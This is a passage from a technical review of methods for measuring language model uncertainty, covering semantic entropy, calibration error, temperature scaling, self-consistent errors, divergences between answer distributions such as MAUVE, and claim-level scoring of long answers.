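Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and the evaluator picks whichever appears more often in five samples. A wins 68% of the time. The winner's share of those five samples averages 0.70, which overestimates its probability. Its share of fresh samples averages 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is lower than 0.6 because B sometimes wins.

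The estimate of 0.54 is too low for A, but it is right on average for whichever answer won, which is the probability a user who receives the winning answer needs. The two biases shrink as the number of samples grows and as the gap between the top two answers widens. Wang and colleagues calculate that with fifty samples, both are negligible once the gap exceeds about 0.2.

They also prove that, on close questions, fresh samples give an overconfident model a lower ECE, but the lower ECE isn't always more accurate. When the gap between the top two answers is between about 0.09 and 0.2, the ECE from fresh samples underestimates the true value by more than the ordinary ECE overestimates it. For an underconfident model, lower confidence would increase the measured ECE.

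Wang and colleagues drew fifty responses per question from each model. Besides SimpleQA, they used PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They also had the models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They counted a missing percentage as 100%, which may exaggerate the overconfidence of the stated figures. Each cell in the table gives the ECE of the cluster share on fresh samples, followed by the ECE of the stated confidence.

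| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.39, 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17, 0.38 | 0.52, 0.79 | 0.31, 0.46 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 0.35, 0.61 | 0.58, 0.73 | 0.30, 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.47, 0.47 |

The cluster share had a lower error than stated confidence in twelve of the fifteen pairings. Stated confidence did better for Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and very slightly better for Mistral on PopQA. Using fresh samples reduced the error in all fifteen pairings, but never by more than 0.02.

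Most of the error therefore does not come from how the evaluator uses the samples. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer made up 83.5% of the samples on average but was correct on only 48% of the questions. Drawing more samples would estimate that average share more precisely, but would not bring it closer to 48%.

### Adjusting the temperature

One way to correct overconfidence is to change the distribution itself through temperature scaling. Lamb and colleagues fitted a single temperature for each model and question set, using questions with known answers, and then sampled at that temperature. They tested this on three instruct models with seven or eight billion parameters.

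The fitted temperature improved calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the models had been poorly calibrated at temperature 1. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, calibration was already good and the main gain was in ranking. Here are the AUROCs of count-based semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
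|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The ranking can change because a new temperature affects which answers are sampled, more for some questions than for others. The table also shows how much a published AUROC can depend on temperature, which is not part of the clustering.

Lamb and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, including one that chooses a separate temperature for every token, but these worked less well overall. They argue that such methods end up fitting filler words that carry no meaning.

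Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers and control over the temperature, which several of the strongest models no longer allow. A single temperature also cannot fix a mistake that a model makes almost every time. If a model gives one wrong string a probability of 0.999 and the right one 0.001, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 only lowers the wrong string's probability to 0.97.

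### The same mistake every time

Chen and colleagues describe a model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Its semantic entropy is zero and its largest cluster has a share of 1, the same values as for a model that always gives the correct answer, Canberra. They argue that semantic entropy and most of its rivals are forms of clustering, so they measure only how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether they are correct, and fail as a safeguard.

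Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge much of this limit. They claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right form of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude learned misconceptions, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that a model produces because training rewarded them.

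How much this matters depends on how often models repeat the same error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They drew fifteen extra samples for every wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

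They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

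The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all agree, so the entropy of those samples is close to zero, while samples vary for some correct answers. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those methods to fail, yet all of them did worse on self-consistent errors.

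These figures also suggest why the AUROC differs so much between tests. It is an average over all wrong answers, so it falls when a larger share of the errors are self-consistent. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.9 on varying errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. For a model that makes thirty varying errors and ten self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC is 0.79. For a better model that makes ten of each, the AUROC drops to about 0.68, although the model is more accurate and the method hasn't changed.

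TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, is close to a worst case for semantic entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on it, using five samples per question. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but both averages were close to zero.

Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their method's AUROC of 0.790 was measured on every kind of error, including those it can't detect, and was still higher than that of a classifier able to detect other kinds. They conclude that confabulations were a major source of errors. That inference was fair for the models they tested, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest it may weaken as models improve.

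One could also reply that an uncertainty score should describe a model's confidence in an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues accept that such a score is useful for research, but argue that people who deploy models need to know when an answer is wrong, and that researchers already judge uncertainty scores by how well they predict correctness.

Even treating the share of samples as a measure of belief assumes that a model's answers vary in the same proportions as its beliefs, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. They used two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace, to test whether the shares behave like coherent beliefs. Supplying the answer to the first step makes the question easier, so confidence shouldn't fall, but it fell on 31% of the questions. Rewording a question changed the confidence by 0.16 on average. Chance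 probably explains part of both results, because two sets of sixteen samples for the same question would typically differ by about 0.14 if the answer had a probability of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues are right that agreement among answers (low entropy) doesn't establish truth, but disagreement (high entropy) is still a reliable warning when a question has only one right answer. If the answers are clustered correctly, at most one cluster can be right, so when the largest has a probability of 0.4, an answer drawn at random will be wrong at least 60% of the time. When the largest cluster has a probability of 1, the answer may be right every time or wrong every time.

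Detecting an error that a model repeats across its samples requires information from outside those samples. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They therefore added a second model's internal states to their classifier, which raised the AUROC on repeated errors for every model and question set they tested. The method needs labelled questions for training and a second model with downloadable weights, and it can't be expected to catch errors that both models make.

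### Several right answers

Disagreement among a model's answers suggests an error only when the question has one right answer. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the example "What is a date?". A date can be a day in the calendar, a fruit or a romantic meeting. If a model gives these three answers equally often, its semantic entropy is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three clusters, even though all three are correct.

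Calibration fails in the same way. A model asked to name a prime number might say 2, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability. Each answer's cluster then has a probability of only 0.25 but is always correct, so the model looks severely underconfident. The mistake is treating a cluster's probability as the chance that it is correct, which makes sense only if no two clusters can both be correct.

Ilia and Aziz propose judging each sampled response separately and reporting the share that is adequate, a score they call PROBAR. If nine of ten samples are adequate, the score is 0.9, whether they express one meaning or nine. A model that repeats the same nonsense ten times scores zero, even though its semantic entropy is also zero, which would indicate no uncertainty about meaning. PROBAR requires no clustering, but it does require a judge that can recognise an adequate answer without comparing it with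 a single reference. If the judge is another language model with the same misconceptions, it will accept a wrong answer such as "Sydney" every time.

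## How can two sets of free-form answers be compared?

An evaluator may want to know whether two models answer a question differently, whether a new prompt changes one model's answers, or whether a model's answers vary in the same way as people's answers to a survey. Each comparison needs a single list of answer classes that covers both sets of answers.

If one model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and another always answers "It's Paris", the total variation distance between their answer distributions is 1 over strings and the KL divergence is infinite. Both are 0 if answers are first grouped by meaning.

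### One list for both sides

Clustering each model's samples separately doesn't produce a shared list. Each of these models would have a single cluster with a share of 1, and so would a model that always replies "Rome". The shares and entropies alone don't show which of the three models agree, because all three have the same share of 1 and an entropy of zero.

Clustering each set separately and then matching the clusters doesn't always work, because the cluster boundaries can differ. For example, the loosened entailment test needs entailment in only one direction, so one model's answers "1889" and "May 1889" form one cluster. Another model's answers "March 1889" and "May 1889" form two, and the first model's cluster matches both.

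Two sets of answers can be compared by pooling them before clustering. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add hedges such as "possibly" or "very likely" according to how consistent their answers were. They wanted the training to change the hedges but not the answers themselves. For each question, they drew twenty answers under each of two conditions, such as before and after training, and clustered all forty together with a language model as the judge. They then calculated the share of each condition's answers that fell in each cluster. This gave two distributions over the same clusters, so they could calculate the total variation distance between them.

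Pooling two sets of twenty answers can require more comparisons, because forty answers form 780 pairs, while each set of twenty forms 190. If the clustering depends on the order of the answers, the evaluator should shuffle the pool. Otherwise, answers from one set will start most of the clusters.

Differences in style are a particular risk. If one model gives short answers and the other long ones, a judge that fails to match short answers with long ones will put their answers in separate clusters, making the total variation 1 even if both models always mean Paris. Hedges could have had this effect in the test by Eikema and colleagues if the judge had treated "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed it" as a different answer from "Woody Allen directed it".

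The two sets of answers don't need to be pooled if a fixed rule labels each answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) compares a model's responses with a distribution stated in the prompt. Software assigns each response to an outcome on a finite list. The list includes "invalid", so the probabilities add up to one. The stated distribution gives "invalid" a probability of zero, so every invalid response counts as a difference.

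With creative writing, the evaluator first has to decide which differences matter. A user interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido. If two models both wrote such stories, the total variation distance between them could be 0 if the stories were grouped by names and 1 if they were grouped by plot.

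### An answer that only one side gives

Even with a shared list of classes, some classes may appear in only one of the two sets. In the Paris example, let P be the model's own distribution, which gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1. Let Q be the distribution after nucleus sampling removes London.

The KL divergence from Q to P, KL(Q‖P), is 0.11, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives London no probability at all. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, R = (P + Q)/2:

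JS = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

R gives every answer at least half the probability that P does, so the ratio P/R never exceeds 2 and KL(P‖R) never exceeds ln 2. The same is true of Q, so the JS divergence is at most 0.69. Here is how much London contributes to each measure:

| Measure | Contribution of London | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0 | 0.11 |
| KL(P‖Q) | infinite | infinite |
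| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.035 | 0.036 |

With small samples, the estimated KL divergence can be infinite by chance. Suppose two identical models answer Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1, and the evaluator draws ten answers from each. There is a 23% chance that London appears in the first sample but not the second, which makes the estimated divergence from the first model to the second infinite.

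*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that, in general, no finite number of samples is enough to estimate KL divergence to a chosen precision, because the evaluator would have to find every string that each model can produce. The paper instead uses total variation to compare language models, for instance when versions of the same open model run by different companies behave differently.

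A common fix is to add a small constant to every cluster's count before calculating the shares. Suppose the first sample has nine Paris answers and one London answer, and the second has ten Paris answers. Adding 1 to each count gives a KL divergence of 0.036, adding 0.5 gives 0.063, and adding 0.01 gives 0.37, so the result depends heavily on the constant, which is chosen arbitrarily.

If token probabilities are available, the evaluator can check whether an answer missing from a model's samples is really improbable. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, which aims to detect ambiguous questions such as "Who won the race?". They generated five clarified versions of each question and sampled ten answers to each version from every model, or 200 answers per question for a group of four models. They pooled the answers,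 clustered them once, and computed the probability that every model gave to each distinct answer under each version. If a model gives "London" a probability of 0.1 but never produces it in ten attempts, this method can still recover the 0.1.

They then measured how far the answers to each clarified version diverged from the average over all versions. A large divergence suggests that the original question was ambiguous. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, this divergence detected the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, while total semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.52, close to guessing.

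This method works best for short answers. A pool of long answers contains only a few of the possible wordings, so two models that give the same answer can appear to give different ones if one varies its wording and the other always uses the same words.

### How much of the difference is chance?

Two samples from the same model usually differ, so the total variation between them is usually above zero even though the true value is zero. Because total variation can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out, and the estimate is too high on average. If a model gives two answers with equal probability and an evaluator draws two sets of twenty, the total variation between the sets averages 0.13. With ten equally likely answers, it averages 0.37.

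A total variation of 0.3 could therefore reflect a real change on one question and chance on another. Eikema and colleagues compared two independent sets of answers from the untrained model to estimate the noise floor, which is the difference to expect when nothing has changed.

The distance between the trained and untrained models' answers was barely above this noise floor. One version of the training, which adds the hedge in a separate sentence at the end, changed the answers less than asking the untrained model to express uncertainty did. The noise floor can't reveal the judge's mistakes caused by differences in style, because both of its samples come from the same model with the same prompt. Such mistakes would have made the trained models look more different, so they don't explain the small shift, but it could be explained by a judge that grouped answers with different meanings together.

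Another option is a measure whose estimate averages zero for identical models, such as the squared distance between the two distributions:

Σ (P(c) − Q(c))² = Σ P(c)² + Σ Q(c)² − 2 Σ P(c)Q(c)

The evaluator can estimate each sum without bias by counting matching pairs of answers, as with the Brier loss from two samples. Depending on the sum, a pair has two answers from the first model, two from the second, or one from each. In the nucleus sampling example, the result is 0.82 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.02.

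The squared distance almost ignores differences between rare answers. If two models each spread their probability evenly over a thousand answers and have none in common, the squared distance is only 0.002, although the total variation is 1.

### MAUVE and large collections of text

Before chatbots were common, researchers used clusters to compare whole collections of machine-written and human-written text. The best-known method, MAUVE, comes from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021). They had a model continue the beginnings of human texts, then measured how close the continuations were to what people had written.

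The method has four steps:

1. Collect samples of human and machine text, about 5,000 of each.
2. Turn every text into a vector with a language model such as GPT-2.
3. Cluster all the vectors together with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres to reduce the distances.
4. Count what share of the human texts and what share of the machine texts fall in each cluster.

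The human texts now have a distribution Q over the k clusters, and the machine texts have a distribution P over the same clusters. KL(P‖Q) is large if the model writes text that people rarely write, such as endless repetition, and KL(Q‖P) is large if the model fails to produce some kinds of human text.

Either divergence can be infinite, so MAUVE compares both distributions with a mixture, R = λQ + (1 − λ)P. At λ = ½, the average of the two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. MAUVE lets λ vary from 0 to 1 and plots a curve through the points

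(exp(−a × KL(P‖R)), exp(−a × KL(Q‖R)))

where a is a scaling constant. The score is the area under this curve. It is at most 1, and higher values mean that the machine text is closer to human text.

The texts continue thousands of different openings, so each cluster groups texts of a similar kind, unlike an answer class, which groups replies that mean the same thing. Two models could score 1 by producing each kind of text as often as each other, even if they disagreed on every fact.

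The number of clusters, k, also matters. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that sampling error grows roughly with √(k/n), where n is the number of texts on each side, while the error from replacing texts with clusters can shrink in proportion to 1/k. The two errors balance when k is proportional to the cube root of n, which is about 17 for 5,000 texts, ignoring constants. They nevertheless defend using many more clusters in practice, because the sampling error is smaller when a few clusters contain most of the texts.

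### Why clusters give a smaller divergence

In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) questioned whether the divergence over MAUVE's clusters approximates the divergence between the original texts. They proved that the KL divergence over clusters cannot exceed the KL divergence over strings.

If a string s belongs to cluster c, then P(s) = P(c) × P(s | c), and the same holds for Q. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into two parts:

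ln(P(s)/Q(s)) = ln(P(c)/Q(c)) + ln(P(s | c)/Q(s | c))

Averaging both sides over strings drawn from P gives

KL over strings = KL over clusters + Σ P(c) × KL(P within c ‖ Q within c)

The last term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so the divergence over strings is at least as large as the one over clusters. The steps are the same as for the grouping rule for entropy.

For example, suppose one model gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The KL divergence from the first model to the second is 0.227 over strings and 0.037 after merging the two Paris strings. Most of the original divergence, 0.190, therefore comes from how the models word the answer Paris. This is the divergence between their wordings when the answer is Paris, 0.211, multiplied by the first model's 0.9 probability of that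 answer.

Total variation can't rise either, because differences in opposite directions cancel when strings are merged. In this example it falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

The proof applies to any grouping, as long as both sides use the same one. Putting every string into a single cluster would reduce both measures to zero. A small divergence over clusters can therefore mean that two models agree or that the clusters are too broad.

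Pimentel and colleagues then tested the approximation on eight text generators (four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods), using 5,000 texts per generator and 500 clusters. For each size of GPT-2, the probabilities estimated from clusters correlated negatively with the model's real string probabilities. Simple models that predict each word from the previous few words did much better, although they too had learned from very little text.

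The cluster version is therefore a poor estimate of the divergence between strings, but it agreed better with people's judgements of text quality for every divergence that Pimentel and colleagues tried. The ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence over clusters did slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve. They conclude that MAUVE's success came from the clusters and not from its new divergence. They tested only eight generators, all based on GPT-2 and writing in English.

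To find out what the clusters miss, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human texts with another 2,500 that they had altered. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect on the divergence. By every cluster-based measure, the texts without articles were closer to normal human writing than the largest GPT-2 model's output was. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect, and shuffling the words or removing all common function words had a very large one. Swapping the first halves of different texts also increased the divergence, so the clusters reflect some grammar and coherence.

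Ignoring missing articles may be harmless when models already write grammatically, but a developer could exploit it to get a good score for bad text. Factual answers pose a more serious problem. Clusters learned from general web text did not predict a text's topic with reasonable accuracy, so they are unlikely to separate "Paris" from "Madrid". Comparing factual answers requires clusters based on what the answers claim.

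### Comparing a model with people

Survey researchers have started to use language models in place of human respondents, so the spread of answers matters as much as the most common one. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) takes its human answers from the game show *Family Feud*. When a hundred people were asked to name something to read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Jo trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to match such distributions and measured the result in two ways.

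The first method computes the model's probability for each answer on the human list and leaves out all other answers. Before training, these probabilities added up to almost 0 on nearly every question. The total variation was still only about 0.5, because the human probabilities add up to 1 and the formula halves the difference. An "other" class for the model's remaining probability would have added another 0.5 and brought the total to 1, the correct value for two distributions with nothing in common. Training reduced the average to 0.45, but this figure is also too low because the model's probabilities still added up to far less than 1, as Jo acknowledges.

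Jo's second method draws 100 answers from the model, clusters them with embeddings, and matches each cluster to a human answer if one is close enough. It then adds up the string probabilities in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to one. On about 30% of questions, none of the model's answers matched the human list before training. Training reduced that share to 20% on new questions, and the average total variation fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

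The second figure is higher than the 0.45 from the first method, but it is more informative because it counts the model's unlisted answers. It still depends on the matching rule. Jo accepted a cosine distance of up to 0.65 (a similarity as low as 0.35), so some clusters may combine different answers. The human answers are also only a sample, and two panels of a hundred people, both holding the views in the example above, would have an average total variation of about 0.08.

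Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models' answers often vary too little to imitate a population. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked it multiple-choice questions from real surveys. In a test with fifty repetitions, 57% of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Across 100 questions, the average total variation distance from the real survey results was 0.46. Varying the option order and the phrasing reduced it to 0.36. Asking the model to state the whole distribution in one reply reduced it the most, to 0.22.

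Jang and colleagues also reworded five open questions, including ones about the country's most important problem and the respondent's main source of news. They put each question to four open models 200 times. Sampling from ten paraphrases of a question raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, while changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01. With paraphrasing, the entropy of Qwen3-8B's answers about its city of residence rose from 0.38 to 2.37 nats.

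Jang and colleagues calculated these entropies without grouping the answers by meaning. They removed differences in capital letters, punctuation and articles, but "inflation" and "rising prices" would still count as different answers. With the original question, Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the most important problem had an entropy of 4.81 nats. The maximum for 200 answers is 5.30 nats, when no two are the same, so much of the 4.81 may be variety in wording. Some of the increase from paraphrasing may be too, because a reworded question can prompt a reworded answer.

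Higher entropy also doesn't mean that the model's answers moved closer to people's, and the test of open questions included no human answers. Testing this would mean pooling human answers with the model's answers to the original and reworded questions, then clustering the whole pool once. Rewording helps if it reduces the total variation distance between the model's answers and the human answers by more than chance would.

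## What if answers are long or only partly alike?

Semantic clustering works best when each answer makes a single claim, such as the name of a capital. A short biography may make ten, and two biographies have the same meaning only if they agree on every one. Suppose two biographies make ten claims each, and each claim has a 90% chance of following from the other biography. If these chances are independent, all twenty claims follow only 12% of the time, so bidirectional entailment usually fails even between paragraphs that mostly agree.

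A list in a single sentence can cause the same problem. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B about which organs lupus affects most. All ten named the skin and kidneys, but they differed on the joints, heart, brain and other parts of the body. Grouping answers only when they give the same list produces seven clusters and an entropy of 1.83 nats, which hides the agreement about skin and kidneys.

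When answers are whole paragraphs, each sample tends to form its own cluster. The count-based entropy of ten samples is then at its maximum of 2.30 nats, whether the paragraphs contradict each other or select different true facts, so it can't help identify false ones. Drawing a hundred samples only raises the maximum to 4.61 nats. Entropy computed from token probabilities can still vary, but with one string in each cluster, it is just an entropy over strings.

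The number of clusters starts to rise with answer length well before answers reach a paragraph. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of clusters for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. That model's answers averaged 4.1 words across five question sets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama-2-7B.

### Breaking a text into claims

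One remedy is to measure uncertainty about each claim separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies written by GPT-4. They found that simply regenerating each sentence doesn't work, because one new sentence may describe the person's family and another their profession. These sentences differ in which fact they mention, even if the model would answer consistently when asked about either fact.

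Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model breaks the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away the facts in it.
3. The original model gives three new, very short answers to each question. Its prompt includes the part of the biography that comes before the claim.
4. The evaluator clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the count-based entropy.
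5. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

Suppose the claim is that a chemist was born in Lyon in 1921. One question asks where she was born, and the new answers are "Lyon", "Lyon" and "Paris". Together with the original claim, these form a cluster of three and a cluster of one, so the entropy is 0.56 nats. Another question asks for the year, and all three answers are "1921", so the entropy is zero. If these were the only two questions, the claim would score the average, 0.28. The highest possible score is ln 4 = 1.39, which the procedure also assigns to a question if more than half the answers are refusals.

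Step 4 uses the loosened entailment test described earlier, which suits the comparison because the original claim is a full sentence and the new answers are only a few words long.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. They checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and labelled 45 false. Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than either an adapted form of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also left the most accurate set of claims when up to about 20% were discarded. When more were discarded, P(True) was slightly better.

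This was a small test of one model. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of around 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05 even if the claims were independent, and claims from the same biography are not. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it needs eighteen new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in this test. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of its errors come from the questions, which sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim.

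### Newer tests on long answers

Zhao and colleagues repeated the claim-by-claim test on a much larger scale. They asked DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash for paragraphs about people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages, and collected 7,407 claims, about a quarter of which were false. Claim-by-claim semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85 across the four pairings of model and question set, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for P(True). The confidence that the models stated for each claim as they listed it did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58.

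The labels partly measure whether Wikipedia supports a claim. For example, the annotators marked as false a claim that Danny Faure focused on economic reform as president of Seychelles, because Wikipedia clearly recorded such reforms only from his time as finance minister.

Zhao and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use the questions. It samples ten complete responses and links each claim to every response that supports it. It then scores each claim's uncertainty from the structure of this network, and well-connected claims get low uncertainty scores. The method's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, which is 0.01 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's.

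An even simpler score may be enough. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several families of methods on the same tasks. The simplest takes m other responses to the same prompt and averages the probability that each one entails the claim:

confidence in a claim = (1/m) Σ P(response j entails the claim)

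This score did at least as well as the more complex ones, including network methods and question-based methods modelled on Farquhar and colleagues' method. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which is unsurprising because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. Bouchard and colleagues found that removing low-confidence claims made the responses considerably more accurate.

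The tests on biographies in *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) included a similar score, the share of sampled responses that entail a claim. Its AUROC averaged 0.83 over six models, ranging from 0.73 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Qwen2. Three scores based on token probabilities averaged 0.62 to 0.65 on the five models for which they were available.

This simple score falls when answers omit a claim, even if none contradict it. If four out of ten biographies mention a birthplace and all four give Lyon, the claim that the person was born in Lyon has a support of only 0.4. Yet the model might give the same answer every time if asked directly for the birthplace.

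### What separate claim scores leave out

Scores for individual claims don't show which claims occur together. Suppose one model describes a person as a chemist born in Lyon in half of its samples and as a painter born in Ghent in the other half. Its entropy is 0.69 nats for the profession and 0.69 for the birthplace. Another model gives the same professions and birthplaces equally often, but independently of each other, so it has the same two scores. The first model produces two different biographies, with a joint entropy of 0.69 nats, while the second produces four, with a joint entropy of 1.39.

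An evaluator also can't work out how likely a whole text is to be correct from separate scores for its claims. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 35% if the errors are independent. But it can be anywhere from zero, if every text contains exactly one false claim, to 90%, if the claims are always all true or all false.

Errors in long texts are often connected. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life to match. Its sampled biographies closely resemble each other, so the invented claims appear well supported. But when the model is asked for the person's profession in a new conversation, its answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure may miss such errors because its prompt includes the text before the claim, including any earlier mistake.

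Fan and colleagues therefore ask their questions without the surrounding text. The model then estimates what share of its new answers contradict the claim or anything before it in the biography. The claim's "faithfulness" is one minus this share. On biographies of lesser-known people, average faithfulness ranged from 0.68 for Mistral to 0.93 for GPT-4o. On more popular topics, it was at least 0.91 for all five models listed.

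They also pass doubt about one claim on to later ones. If F is a claim's faithfulness, the weight of claim i is

Wᵢ = Σ (1 − Fⱼ) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over claims j = 1 to i

where λ controls how quickly the effect fades. Suppose that 80% of the new answers contradict the first claim, the person's profession, and none contradict the next two. With λ = 0.5, the three weights are 0.80, 0.49 and 0.29, so the later claims remain suspect. The final score multiplies this weight by the share of responses that support the claim. As printed, this formula gives an uncertainty of zero to a claim that no response supports, so the weight is easier to interpret on its own.

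### Kernel language entropy

A different remedy keeps each answer whole but allows two answers to be partly alike. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method puts the similarities between all the answers in a table called a kernel, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. The kernel's eigenvalues are never negative and also add up to one, so they have an entropy:

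kernel language entropy = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue. For two answers with similarity w, the kernel has ½ in both diagonal cells and w/2 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are (1 + w)/2 and (1 − w)/2.

| Similarity w | Eigenvalues | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |

When semantic entropy counts each answer equally, it can give only the first or last value, because the answers either share a cluster or don't. Kernel language entropy varies smoothly between them. Nikitin and colleagues prove that it includes semantic entropy as a special case. If similarities are 1 within clusters and 0 between them, the non-zero eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the answers. For nine Paris answers and one London answer, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which give the same 0.33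 nats as semantic entropy.

In practice, an NLI model compares each pair of answers in both directions. Entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the sum of the two scores is the strength of the link between the answers. The best version then applies a "heat kernel", which also makes two answers more similar if both resemble a third. Before scaling, the kernel is e^(−tL), where L is the network's Laplacian and t sets how far similarity spreads.

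With the paper's default of t = 0.3 and the ordinary Laplacian, ten answers have a kernel entropy of 0.15 nats if they all entail each other, 1.30 if every pair is neutral, and 2.30 if every pair is contradictory. Semantic entropy would be 2.30 in both the neutral and contradictory cases, so unlike kernel entropy, it doesn't distinguish answers that merely differ from answers that conflict.

This doesn't fully solve the problem for paragraph-length answers. If an NLI model labels every pair of long texts neutral, the kernel entropy is also constant, at 1.30 rather than 2.30. Using the NLI model's probabilities instead of its labels would preserve more detail. Nikitin and colleagues expect their method's advantage to grow with longer and more nuanced answers, but they tested it on one-sentence answers.

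### Nearest neighbours and average similarity

Nguyen and colleagues also compute uncertainty directly from similarities, but without eigenvalues. Their nearest-neighbour entropy for n answers is

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where f is the similarity between two answers and τ is a constant, normally 1. The exponential gives close matches more weight, so each answer's score depends most on its nearest neighbours and less on odd answers far away. For f, they use ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order.

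The result is not on the usual entropy scale. For two answers, it is −1.69 if their ROUGE-L similarity is 1, −1.47 if the similarity is 0.5, and −1.31 if the similarity is 0. Only the order of the values matters, and higher values indicate more uncertainty.

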